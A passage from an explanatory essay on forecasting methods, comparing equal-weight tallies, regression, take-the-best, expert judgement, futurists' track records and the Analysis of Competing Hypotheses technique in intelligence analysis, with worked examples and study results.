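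A tally doesn't always match a fitted model, however. Einhorn and Hogarth's early analysis found that tallies did well when the cues explained no more than half of the variation, when there were at most ten cases per cue, and when the cues were correlated. Predictability matters because a clear pattern takes less data to find. Suppose the best weights for four cues correlated 0.80 with the outcome instead of 0.50, and the tally fell short by the same proportion, at 0.76. By Browne's formula, fitted weights would then match the tally after about 21 cases instead of 84.

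The same problem affects any explicit model with many quantities estimated from a handful of past events. It applies less directly to structured analysis in which people supply the numbers from judgement. Those numbers can also vary between analysts, but Browne's formula doesn't measure that variation.

### The test on 20 data sets

Early demonstrations slightly favoured the tally because researchers tested regression, but not the tally, on new cases. In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this using 20 data sets, half of them from a textbook on regression. Each task was to pick which of two objects scored higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The table shows the average share of correct choices.

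| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |

Regression fit the known data best but predicted new data worst. Its accuracy fell nine points on new data, while that of the two simple rules fell four each. Take-the-best, which stops at the first cue that separates the two objects, predicted best and used less than a third of the information. The result surprised even decision theorists. When Gigerenzer and Brighton's group asked audiences to guess it beforehand, the experienced ones expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

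The tally beat regression by only one percentage point, though, and the conditions suited simple rules. Collins, in a review of *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, the book that reported the test, notes that many of the data sets had only 10 to 30 objects and only two had more than 100. The researchers also gave regression only the direction in which each cue pointed. When they gave it the cues' actual values, it got 76 per cent right on new data, the same as take-the-best. A Bayesian network, which is a more complex method, beat take-the-best by three points.

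Şimşek and Buckmann ran a larger test on 63 data sets with between 13 and 601 objects. When they trained each method on half of the objects, the tally came last, with 72.5 per cent of choices correct, compared with 74.7 for logistic regression, 74.3 for take-the-best and 73.4 for a rule that used only one cue. When they trained the methods on just a few pairs of objects, the tally was generally the most accurate. Both findings fit the trade-off between bias and variance, and they suggest that a tally is a good choice when data are scarce and a slightly worse one when data are plentiful.

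### Why people lose to their own cues

A tally's success against regression doesn't fully explain why people do worse than simple sums of cues they chose themselves. If weights hardly matter, an expert who looks at the right cues should do nearly as well as the sum. The lens model equation, which the previous section applied to Goldberg's psychologists, separates two possible sources of error. Wrong weights lower G, the match between the person's weighted sum of the cues and the best one. Inconsistency lowers Rₛ, which measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces the person's judgements. If the person has no valid insight beyond the sum, C is zero and accuracy is G × Rₑ × Rₛ, where Rₑ is how well the best sum predicts the outcome.

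Suppose an expert judges cases from the four cues above, weighting them equally and adding no special insight. Rₑ is 0.50, and G is 0.95 because the tally is close to the best sum. If she were perfectly consistent, she would match the tally's accuracy of 0.47. If she were only as consistent as Goldberg's average psychologist, with an Rₛ of 0.77, her accuracy would fall to 0.37 because she applied the same weights unevenly.

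Wrong weights can hurt people's predictions more than inconsistency does. For Goldberg's average psychologist, perfect consistency would have added only 0.03 to the correlation of 0.28, while the best weights, applied just as inconsistently, would have raised it to about 0.40. Inconsistency mattered more among the Illinois students who predicted grades. Models of those judges scored 0.50 against the judges' own 0.33, and switching to equal weights added another 0.10. Inconsistency is therefore only part of why people predict less accurately than formulas, and how large a part depends on the task.

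Rₛ is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency. Someone who consistently followed a complicated rule, in which one cue mattered only when another was high, would still get a low Rₛ. Showing people the same cases twice can distinguish inconsistency from a complicated rule. In one of the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues pooled, nine physicians judged the probability of heart disease in 280 patient cases, with 60 repeats. In practice, these complicated rules seem to matter little. The average C in earlier research was only about 0.08, so Kaufmann and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

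Dawes thought people were bad at weighting cues because the cues come in units that are hard to compare. To trade 70 points on an entrance test against 0.4 of a grade, a professor would have to know how widely each varies among applicants and how well each predicts success, and most professors know neither. Experience may not teach people to weight cues better. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that business managers get little feedback on their judgements, and that doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was right because the patient doesn't come back.

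People are much better at noticing what is relevant than at combining that information. Dawes compares them to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than other experts but know which ones to look at.

### What a tally needs

The first requirement is good cues, because irrelevant ones degrade the signal. On a forum post about Dawes's paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, the poster made this point to a commenter who had argued that experts needn't select cues carefully because irrelevant ones would cancel out. If four useless cues, unrelated to the outcome or to anything else, are added to the four good ones, the tally falls from 0.47 to 0.37. By Browne's formula, weights fitted on 30 cases would do about as badly, at 0.36. With 200 cases they would recover to 0.47, because regression gives useless cues almost no weight once it has enough data. A tally can't reduce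 a cue's weight, so somebody must remove weak cues beforehand.

Sometimes a tally needs structured analysis first. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, and both sides of the dispute brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Dawes recounts how the psychologists Hammond and Adelman split the question in two. Policymakers said a bullet should stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on those three points. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones, and found a bullet that was better on all three points than the one in use. The city council accepted it. All but eight bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, so any weights would have picked one of those eight. Splitting up the question contributed more than the tally, which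 only had to choose among the eight.

A tally also depends on knowing which way each cue points. Mistakenly reversing the weakest of the four cues lowers the correlation from 0.47 to 0.40, and reversing the strongest instead lowers it to 0.20. Wainer advises leaving out any cue whose direction is unclear. Directions are easier to learn than weights. Şimşek and Buckmann calculated that a forecaster who guesses a cue's direction from a single informative comparison between two cases can expect at least 83 per cent of the accuracy the cue could ever provide. The direction must also hold whatever the values of the other cues, a condition Dawes calls conditional monotonicity, but the relationship doesn't have to be linear.

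Weights start to matter when two cues strongly oppose each other, meaning that cases high on one tend to be low on the other. This can happen among students a university has already admitted, since anyone with poor grades probably needed a high test score to get in. Suppose one forecaster counts cue X double and another counts cue Y double before adding the two cues. Their totals correlate 0.80 if X and Y are unrelated, and 0.93 if X and Y correlate 0.5. But if X and Y correlate −0.5, the totals correlate only 0.50. At −0.8 the totals are uncorrelated, so forecasters who agree on the cues could make unrelated predictions.

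The last condition is a stable environment. Browne's formula assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, and the tests on 20 and 63 data sets met that assumption by splitting existing data. These tests show how well methods work with small samples, but provide little evidence about how well they work when the world changes after the forecaster has built the rule.

Equal weights can remain accurate when the relative strengths of the cues change. Suppose the strongest and weakest of the four cues swap places, so that their correlations with the outcome become 0.2 and 0.4. The tally still scores 0.47, while the score from the previously best weights falls from 0.50 to 0.40. A cue that changes direction does much more damage to both methods. If the strongest cue's correlation goes from 0.4 to −0.4 and everything else stays the same, the tally's score drops to 0.16 and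 the score from the old weights drops to zero.

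## When do simple cue rules fail?

A tally can fail when one of its cues changes direction. It can also fail while all its cues still work, if a fact it has no cue for decides the case. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book argued for using formulas, described this problem himself.

### The broken leg

Suppose an equation uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to predict a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor says he has just broken his leg. The forecast should now be lower, but the equation has no cue for a broken leg because hardly any professors in the data had one. Changing the weights on the other cues wouldn't help.

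In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Meehl explained why the broken-leg example is unusual. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and a broken leg almost always keeps people at home, whatever their other traits. That prediction doesn't depend on a doubtful theory. A clinician who overrules a formula because a patient seemed hostile in an interview has a much weaker reason.

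A forecaster who overrules the formula too readily can do worse than one who never overrules it. Suppose the formula gives the professor a 90 per cent chance of going out on each of 1,000 evenings, and he goes out on 900 of them. A forecaster who always says "yes" is right 900 times. If his leg is in plaster on ten of the evenings he stays in, and she says "no" on those, she is right 910 times. Now suppose she also says "no" on 50 evenings when he looks tired, and tiredness lowers his chance of going out to 80 per cent. She gains ten evenings and loses 40, which leaves her with 880 correct forecasts, fewer than if she had always followed the formula.

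The tiredness was informative, but reversing a yes-or-no prediction helps only when a new fact pushes its probability below half. A forecaster who states probabilities can use weaker evidence, because she can move from 90 to 80 per cent and improve her Brier score a little.

Experts who are free to overrule a formula usually do it too often. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a test on diagnosing progressive brain damage. The formula was right in 83 per cent of new cases, and clinicians using unaided judgement were right in about 60 per cent. Clinicians who saw the formula's answers before deciding improved to about 70 per cent, which was still less accurate than the formula alone.

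Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found the same tendency among managers at 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether each applicant was in the top, middle or bottom group but could still hire anyone. Using the test lengthened the average hire's stay by about 15 per cent. Given similar applicants, managers who made more exceptions to the test results ended up with worse staff. They should have ended up with better staff if they made exceptions because they had noticed something the test missed.

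The main measure was how long people stayed, and a manager may reasonably care about other things. An average can also hide some excellent exceptions. An employer could look for these by recording each exception a manager makes, along with the test's recommendation, and checking later whether the manager or the test was right.

### Rare events

A rule that uses no cues and always predicts that a rare event will not happen is right almost every time, but it is useless to anyone who needs a warning.

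Suppose the leak detectors at a chemical plant go off 1,000 times and only one alarm is real. One forecaster always predicts no leak. A second gives every alarm a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, which is the base rate. A third studies each alarm, gives a 20 per cent chance to five of them, including the real one, and zero to the rest. The third forecaster's Brier score is (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 1,000, or 0.0008. The table also shows the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

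| Forecaster | Brier score | Total logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 0.0010 | Infinite |
| 0.1 per cent every time | 0.0010 | 7.9 |
| 20 per cent for five alarms | 0.0008 | 2.5 |

The third forecaster has narrowed 1,000 alarms down to five, but this improves her Brier score by only 0.0002. The gap between superforecasters and the best AI models on ForecastBench was 0.017, which is 85 times as large. On a long list of questions where most have safe answers, averaging would hide her skill. The logarithmic score shows it much more clearly, but it penalises forecasters who are certain and wrong so heavily that a single mistake can outweigh all their other forecasts.

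The difference is clearer when measured in money. If clearing the plant costs £10,000 and missing a real leak costs £20 million, following the first forecaster's advice costs £20 million, clearing the plant for every alarm costs £10 million, and clearing it only for the third forecaster's five alarms costs £50,000.

Track records can also favour the wrong forecaster. If each alarm has a one-in-1,000 chance of being real, about 60 per cent of runs of 500 alarms will contain no real alarm. In those runs, a forecaster who always says "never" has a perfect score, while a careful one will have judged some false alarms to be real. A manager who promotes people on their records will therefore tend to choose those who say "never". Once there are several of them, their agreement will look like independent confirmation, though they all use the same rule.

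Detailed analysis doesn't reliably solve the problem. Loungani (2001), in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?*, looked at 60 recessions worldwide in the 1990s. The average forecast of professional economists had predicted two of them a year ahead. Many of these economists had models and plenty of data, yet their forecasts were barely more useful for spotting recessions than the rule "no recession next year".

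### Thirteen keys and 31 elections

The best-known tally in politics is the "Keys to the White House". Allan Lichtman, a historian, and Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a geophysicist who worked on earthquake prediction, built it in the early 1980s from the US presidential elections of 1860 to 1980. It has 13 true-or-false statements, such as that the economy is not in recession during the campaign, that the administration has had no major scandal and that the challenger is not charismatic. If six or more are false, the tally predicts that the party in the White House will lose.

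Each key counts equally, so Lichtman had no weights to fit. But he did have to choose the keys and the threshold, and he had only 31 elections to choose them from. Fitting keys to so few elections can match past results well even when the keys have no predictive value. If someone answered 200 questions unrelated to elections by tossing a coin for each question in each election year, the answers to about 15 of them would match the winner in at least 20 of the 31 elections. A majority vote of 13 of those would match about 28 of the 31 results, but it would predict new elections no better than a coin toss.

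Lichtman's keys have done better than that, probably because several of them, such as the state of the economy, plainly matter to voters. But his record is less impressive than its reputation. In 2000 his keys pointed to Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency. In 2016 they pointed to Donald Trump, who won the presidency without winning the popular vote. Both predictions count as correct only if the definition of winning changes between the two elections. If either definition is applied throughout, the keys were right in nine of the ten elections from 1984 to 2020.

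In September 2024, Lichtman counted three keys against the Democrats and left two foreign policy keys undecided. Even five keys against them would have been too few to predict a loss, so he forecast that Kamala Harris would win. She lost both the presidency and the popular vote.

One miss doesn't show that the keys are worthless. The rule was right in nine of 11 elections, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 98 per cent. The miss counts more against how confidently Lichtman used the rule. The final models from Nate Silver and the website FiveThirtyEight, based largely on polls, both gave Harris about a 50 per cent chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. Lichtman's flat prediction that she would win, read as 100 per cent, scores 1.

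The 2024 election also showed how much a tally can depend on judgement. Silver went through the same 13 statements that autumn and thought at least seven favoured Trump. Adding up the answers by a fixed rule doesn't make the forecast objective if two informed people can reach opposite predictions because they disagree about who is charismatic or what counts as a foreign-policy success.

### When there is plenty of data

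Small samples favour simple methods, and for decades many forecasting researchers believed that simple methods were more accurate in almost all situations. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. None of the papers favoured complexity on balance. In the 25 papers that reported figures, complex methods had 27 per cent more error on average.

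Green and Armstrong use an unusual definition of "simple" in their review, though. They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has and however much work went into it. A tally of 50 cues can qualify, as can splitting a question into parts, so the review supports some kinds of structured analysis as well as cue-counting. They also judged for themselves which methods were complex, and one research team disputed how the review had treated its results on neural networks.

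The review came out just before the evidence changed. Spyros Makridakis has run a series of competitions in which teams forecast thousands of real data series without seeing the later values. Green and Armstrong cite the first of these, from 1982, in which a basic form of exponential smoothing had 12 per cent less error than a Bayesian method. Exponential smoothing forecasts from an average of past values that gives the most weight to recent ones.

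In the fourth competition, M4, in 2018, teams forecast 100,000 time series. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and had nearly 10 per cent less error than the main benchmark, an average of three simple smoothing methods. But all six purely machine-learning entries did worse than the benchmark.

Complex methods won more decisively in M5 in 2020, where teams predicted daily sales of about 3,000 products in ten Walmart stores. The winning team had 22 per cent less error than the best simple benchmark, again a form of exponential smoothing. The top 50 teams all beat it by more than 14 per cent, which is too many large wins to be luck. Yet only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat the benchmark. Averaging over complex methods, as Green and Armstrong do, can therefore make them look worse than simple ones even in a contest that the best of them win easily.

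The trade-off between bias and variance explains why Walmart's data suited complex models. Sales of one product in one shop are too erratic for a model to learn much from them about the effects of holidays or price cuts. A model that learns from some 30,000 related series can estimate those effects precisely, so its variance is small, and a simple rule that ignores them is less accurate because of its bias. Election forecasters can't get that many related elections to learn from.

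More data improves forecasts only if it adds predictive information, as research on reoffending shows. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, gave people on an online work site short descriptions of 1,000 defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. These people had no training or aids, and were right about 62 per cent of the time. COMPAS, a commercial tool, was right 65 per cent of the time. Its questionnaire has 137 items, though its maker says the risk score uses only six inputs. A fitted formula with two cues, age and number of previous convictions, reached 67 per cent, and a more flexible model with seven cues did no better.

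Many people took this to mean that an expensive algorithm was no better than a random member of the public. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But unlike a judge setting bail, the original participants had learned after every answer whether they were right. When Lin and colleagues removed this feedback, the algorithms did clearly better than people. The algorithms also did better than people when both received a fuller list of risk factors. The extra facts were therefore more useful to the algorithms than to people using unaided judgement, which fits Dawes's view that people choose cues better than they combine them. Neither study tested people who followed a structured procedure.

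### One idea for everything

A rule that works well in one field can fail when people apply it to others. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that all technological progress speeds up exponentially, as it had in computing, and he applied this to life expectancy. By his account, life expectancy had risen by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth and almost half a year every year by 2001. He predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. In the United States, it rose by about two years in total over that decade, and in 2021, during the pandemic, it was lower than when he wrote.

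Much of the earlier gain in life expectancy came from preventing deaths in childhood, and a country can do that only once. Kurzweil could have learned this by examining the causes of the gain, but not from the shape of the curve. Pessimists have made the same kind of mistake. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, reasoning from population growth, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Farmers increased their harvests, and the famines he described did not happen.

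These failures don't count against trend extrapolation in general. The crude rules that outperformed Tetlock's experts continued each quantity's recent rate of change. Kurzweil instead assumed that the rate itself would keep rising and defended this with a general law about technology.

To test fairly whether people with detailed knowledge of a subject forecast better than simple cue rules, one has to choose the forecasters before looking at how they did. In the mid-1990s, memos by Bill Gates and others at Microsoft foresaw how the internet would develop, including the danger that the web browser would become more important than Windows, but people remember those memos because their predictions came true. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, who ran the same company and had equally good information, said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

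Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to do this in 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He picked the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, who were famous for their stories rather than their forecasts. He commissioned the firm Arb Research to search about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and score them. The table covers the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The second column of percentages is stricter than Karnofsky's own figures because it counts every ambiguous case or near miss as wrong.

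| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous counted as wrong | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky concludes that the three were collectively mediocre but far from clueless. That seems fair for Asimov and Clarke, but the percentages have no baseline, because nobody knows how a sensible person of the time would have scored on the same predictions.

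The scores also depend on how generously someone reads the text. Commenters on Karnofsky's LessWrong post argued about several of Heinlein's scores. In 1949, Heinlein wrote that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb had marked this as correct, but after one reader objected that it was wrong, the firm's researcher agreed to change it to "ambiguous". Another commenter suspected that the sample was biased after all, since a writer whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous might never have joined the Big Three.

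Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate over longer horizons. Karnofsky cites two projects that graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. Of those for 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and 52 per cent were flatly false. These results depend heavily on the "weakly true" category, and a grader who took each prediction literally would give him much lower marks.

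Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a famous work of professional futurism, got about 45 per cent of its forecasts right. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser reads the book as claiming 90 to 95 per cent confidence in them. At 90 per cent, its Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than if it had given every forecast a 50 per cent chance. Kahn and Wiener would have been useful forecasters of what might happen if they had expressed appropriate uncertainty.

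*Futurism's Track Record* concludes that past futurists were often right about what would become technically possible, and much better at predicting it than their educated contemporaries. However, they tended to expect it too soon and had little idea of the social consequences. These conclusions are based on impressions from wide reading, not on a count.

All these writers relied mostly on unaided judgement. Karnofsky argues that forecasters of advanced AI should do better, because they have spent thousands of hours setting out evidence and counter-arguments and have practised giving calibrated probabilities. A commenter on his post expected them to do somewhat worse than the science fiction writers, arguing that think tanks and consultants write long reports partly to look respectable, and that this distorts the reasoning more than the extra work improves it. They disagree about whether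 structure improves accuracy or only appearance, and neither offered a scored comparison.

### When can experts trust their intuition?

If rules can fail in all these ways, a forecaster needs to know when an expert's feeling that "this case is different" deserves attention. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote a joint answer in 2009. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition was excellent.

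Klein's evidence includes nurses in newborn intensive care units, some of whom could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A formula built from textbooks would have left out the unpublished signs and might have counted the reversed ones the wrong way.

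Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that such skill requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and enough practice and feedback to learn them. The nurses had seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones were infected. Someone picking shares lacks valid cues, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Feeling certain is no substitute for either condition, since false intuitions can feel just as convincing as true ones.

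People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

Even experts may be skilled at only part of their job. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors may be better at assessing unpaid bills than at spotting signs of fraud. So a person who overrules a formula needs a record of being right about that kind of exception, not just general expertise.

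Long-range forecasters get little timely feedback. Someone who starts making 30-year forecasts at 35 will see the first results at 65, too late to use most of the lessons. Practice on one-year questions helps only to the extent that the same cues still matter 30 years out.

It is harder to say whether long-range questions have enough regularity. Kahneman and Klein think that large-scale history has too little. They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and they call long-term political forecasting "simply impossible". But they rely on Tetlock's study, in which simple extrapolation was more accurate than the experts, so there was some regularity for a forecaster to use. Forecasters have long records of population, economic growth and the price of computing, but whether they use intuition or a tally,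 they have no good set of past cases for a new kind of weapon or a machine that surpasses human experts.

For complex questions that don't recur, Armstrong and Green (2017), in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, advise forecasters to use a structured method instead of unaided expert judgement, unless a simple heuristic has already proved accurate on such questions. The advice against unaided judgement is reasonable, but following prescribed steps doesn't provide the feedback that such questions lack. A structured method must therefore also prove accurate on questions whose answers arrive soon enough to check.

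## Do structured analytic techniques make analysts more accurate?

Intelligence agencies have long used structured methods, called structured analytic techniques, on complex questions that rarely recur. They teach these techniques in short courses. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) recounts that the techniques were optional in the United States until a 2004 law required agencies to use them, after the failures of the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Britain and other countries adopted similar reforms.

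Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best-known structured analytic techniques. A 2009 US government handbook calls it highly effective for large amounts of data but cites no evidence.

### A tally inside eight steps

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) for analysts who settle on a favourite explanation early and then look for support. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter on ACH gives eight steps.

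The analyst first lists the possible hypotheses, ideally with colleagues who have different perspectives, and then the evidence for and against each. She draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and works along each row, marking whether that piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. Next she deletes evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart. She then works down the columns and ranks the hypotheses by how much evidence contradicts them. Finally, she checks whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and lists future events that would suggest she was wrong.

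Suppose a country has massed troops on its neighbour's border, and an analyst must judge whether it is holding an exercise or preparing to attack. The percentages, which are invented, are the chances of seeing each piece of evidence if a given hypothesis is true.

| Evidence | Chance if exercise | Chance if attack | Exercise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government denies planning an attack | 90% | 90% | + | + |
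| The army has moved blood supplies to the border | 5% | 60% | − | + |
| The government announced the troop movements in advance | 60% | 30% | + | − |
| Officers' families still live near the border | 80% | 40% | + | − |
| Number of minuses | | | 1 | 2 |

The denial is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the analyst deletes it in step 4. That leaves one minus against an exercise and two against an attack. By Heuer's rule, the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely, so she concludes that it is an exercise. The pluses hardly matter, because it is easy to find evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. Step 5 is therefore a form of cue-counting, since the analyst adds up contradictions with equal weights.

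Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives a different answer. If the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, it says

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio for item 1 × ratio for item 2 × …

Each ratio is the chance of seeing the item if an attack is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if this is an exercise. The ratio is 12 for the blood supplies, 1 for the denial and ½ for each of the other two items. Their product is 3. If the analyst initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, she should now put the probability of an attack at 75 per cent. The tally favoured an exercise because it gave one very strong piece of evidence the same weight as a weak one.

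Now suppose that only one in ten such build-ups in the past led to an attack. The odds of an attack are then 1 to 9 before the evidence and 3 to 9 after it, which is a probability of 25 per cent. The tally now favours the more likely hypothesis, but only because its two omissions, the base rate and the strength of the evidence, happen to cancel out. It also doesn't show that the chance of an attack is as high as one in four.

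Analysts can give strong contradictions extra weight. If they give the blood supplies a double minus, the two hypotheses tie. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes software that subtracts between 0.5 and 4 points for a contradiction, depending on how strong it is and how reliable and relevant the evidence is. If it subtracts 4 points for the blood supplies and 1 for each of the other two items, an attack gets the better score. The same facts can therefore lead to any of the three answers, depending on how the analyst grades them. None of these scoring schemes includes the base rate.

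Heuer called the count "only a rough ranking" and told analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also suggested that they could fill each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities, but counting minuses discards most of the information in them.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Early evidence favoured ACH. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites a 2000 paper by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, who found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Most later studies were very small and measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In a study of 24 participants, ACH reduced this bias in non-analysts but not in analysts.

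Mandel and his colleagues measured the accuracy of 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly split the analysts into two groups of 25. One group took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a test problem. The other group used whatever approach they liked and took the course afterwards.

In the problem, the analysts had to give the probability that a captive belonged to each of four tribes in an invented region. He had supplied 12 facts about himself under a truth serum, so the analysts could trust these. They also knew how common each fact was in each tribe. For example, he was under 40, as were 10 per cent of the Acanda and 90 per cent of the Conda.

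Mandel and colleagues treated the answer from Bayes' rule as correct, assuming the facts were independent within each tribe. The last two columns below are further calculations from the same data. One applies Bayes' rule but ignores the sizes of the tribes. The other is a simple ACH-style tally, which counts a fact against a tribe if the fact is true of fewer than half of the tribe's members.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if tribe sizes are ignored | Facts against |
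|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% | 5 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% | 5 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% | 5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% | 7 |

The tally is almost useless on this problem because three tribes tie for first place and the Dengo, the second most likely tribe, come last. An analyst who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but forgot the base rates would choose the Acanda, the least likely tribe.

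On average, the ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21. Random numbers were off by 33. The gap of 5 points could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from the ACH group being 2 points more accurate to 11 points less accurate. The study therefore doesn't prove that ACH made the analysts less accurate, but it makes a large benefit on this kind of problem unlikely.

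Much of the error came from probabilities that were too high overall. The four probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but their sum averaged 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other. Tetlock's experts had made the same mistake when they imagined various futures in detail.

ACH did help analysts recognise which facts were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But within the ACH group, the analysts whose ratings were best were hardly more accurate about the tribes. The technique did not help analysts combine the facts into accurate probabilities.

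The researchers then adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them total 100 per cent, so that 20, 30, 40 and 30, for instance, became 15, 25, 35 and 25. This reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15 and almost eliminated the gap between them. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts.

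These improvements are less impressive when compared with simple baselines. Giving every tribe 25 per cent, which ignores all the evidence, would have produced an error of about 13 points, and using the tribes' shares of the population would have produced about 10. Even after correction, the typical analyst did worse than the 25 per cent guess, and the average of all 50 analysts was barely better than the population shares. Random answers also improved about as much when the researchers corrected and averaged them. But averaging did make the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it could not do for random answers.

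### What the analysts wrote down

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written working of the same 50 analysts in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. The paper helps explain the result, but it isn't a second test. The totals vary because some untrained analysts left too little working to judge.

| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
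| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Picked the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Guessing would have produced about six correct choices in each group. The trained analysts followed several of Heuer's steps, but only five counted only the contradictions, as the method requires. Nineteen also added up the supporting evidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how ACH performs after half a day's training than of how it performs when used as Heuer designed it.

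Twenty of the 25 untrained analysts made up some kind of scoring rule, and 14 drew a matrix laid out like Heuer's. So the experiment largely compared an official procedure with improvised ones, many of them also tallies, rather than with unaided judgement.

Consistency seemed to matter more than training. Across both groups, four of the five analysts who applied their scoring rule the same way throughout picked the right tribe, compared with nine of the other 29. Five people are too few to prove much, but the result agrees with Goldberg's finding that psychologists lost accuracy by applying their own weights inconsistently.

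### Informants who may be wrong

Real evidence seldom comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer cases, in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check finding that one of these was "likely" or "highly likely", and a claim from each of two informants who differed in reliability. Participants either used ACH, after a one-slide introduction, or worked without a set technique.

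The cases had no true answers, so the researchers tested whether participants' judgements were coherent. Participants first gave a probability for each phrase and each grade of informant, and the researchers put these numbers into Bayes' rule. For example, a participant might read "likely" as 75 per cent and trust one informant 55 per cent and the other 95 per cent. If the background check and the weaker informant point to a street artist but the stronger informant points to a gang member, Bayes' rule gives "street artist" a probability of 16 per cent.

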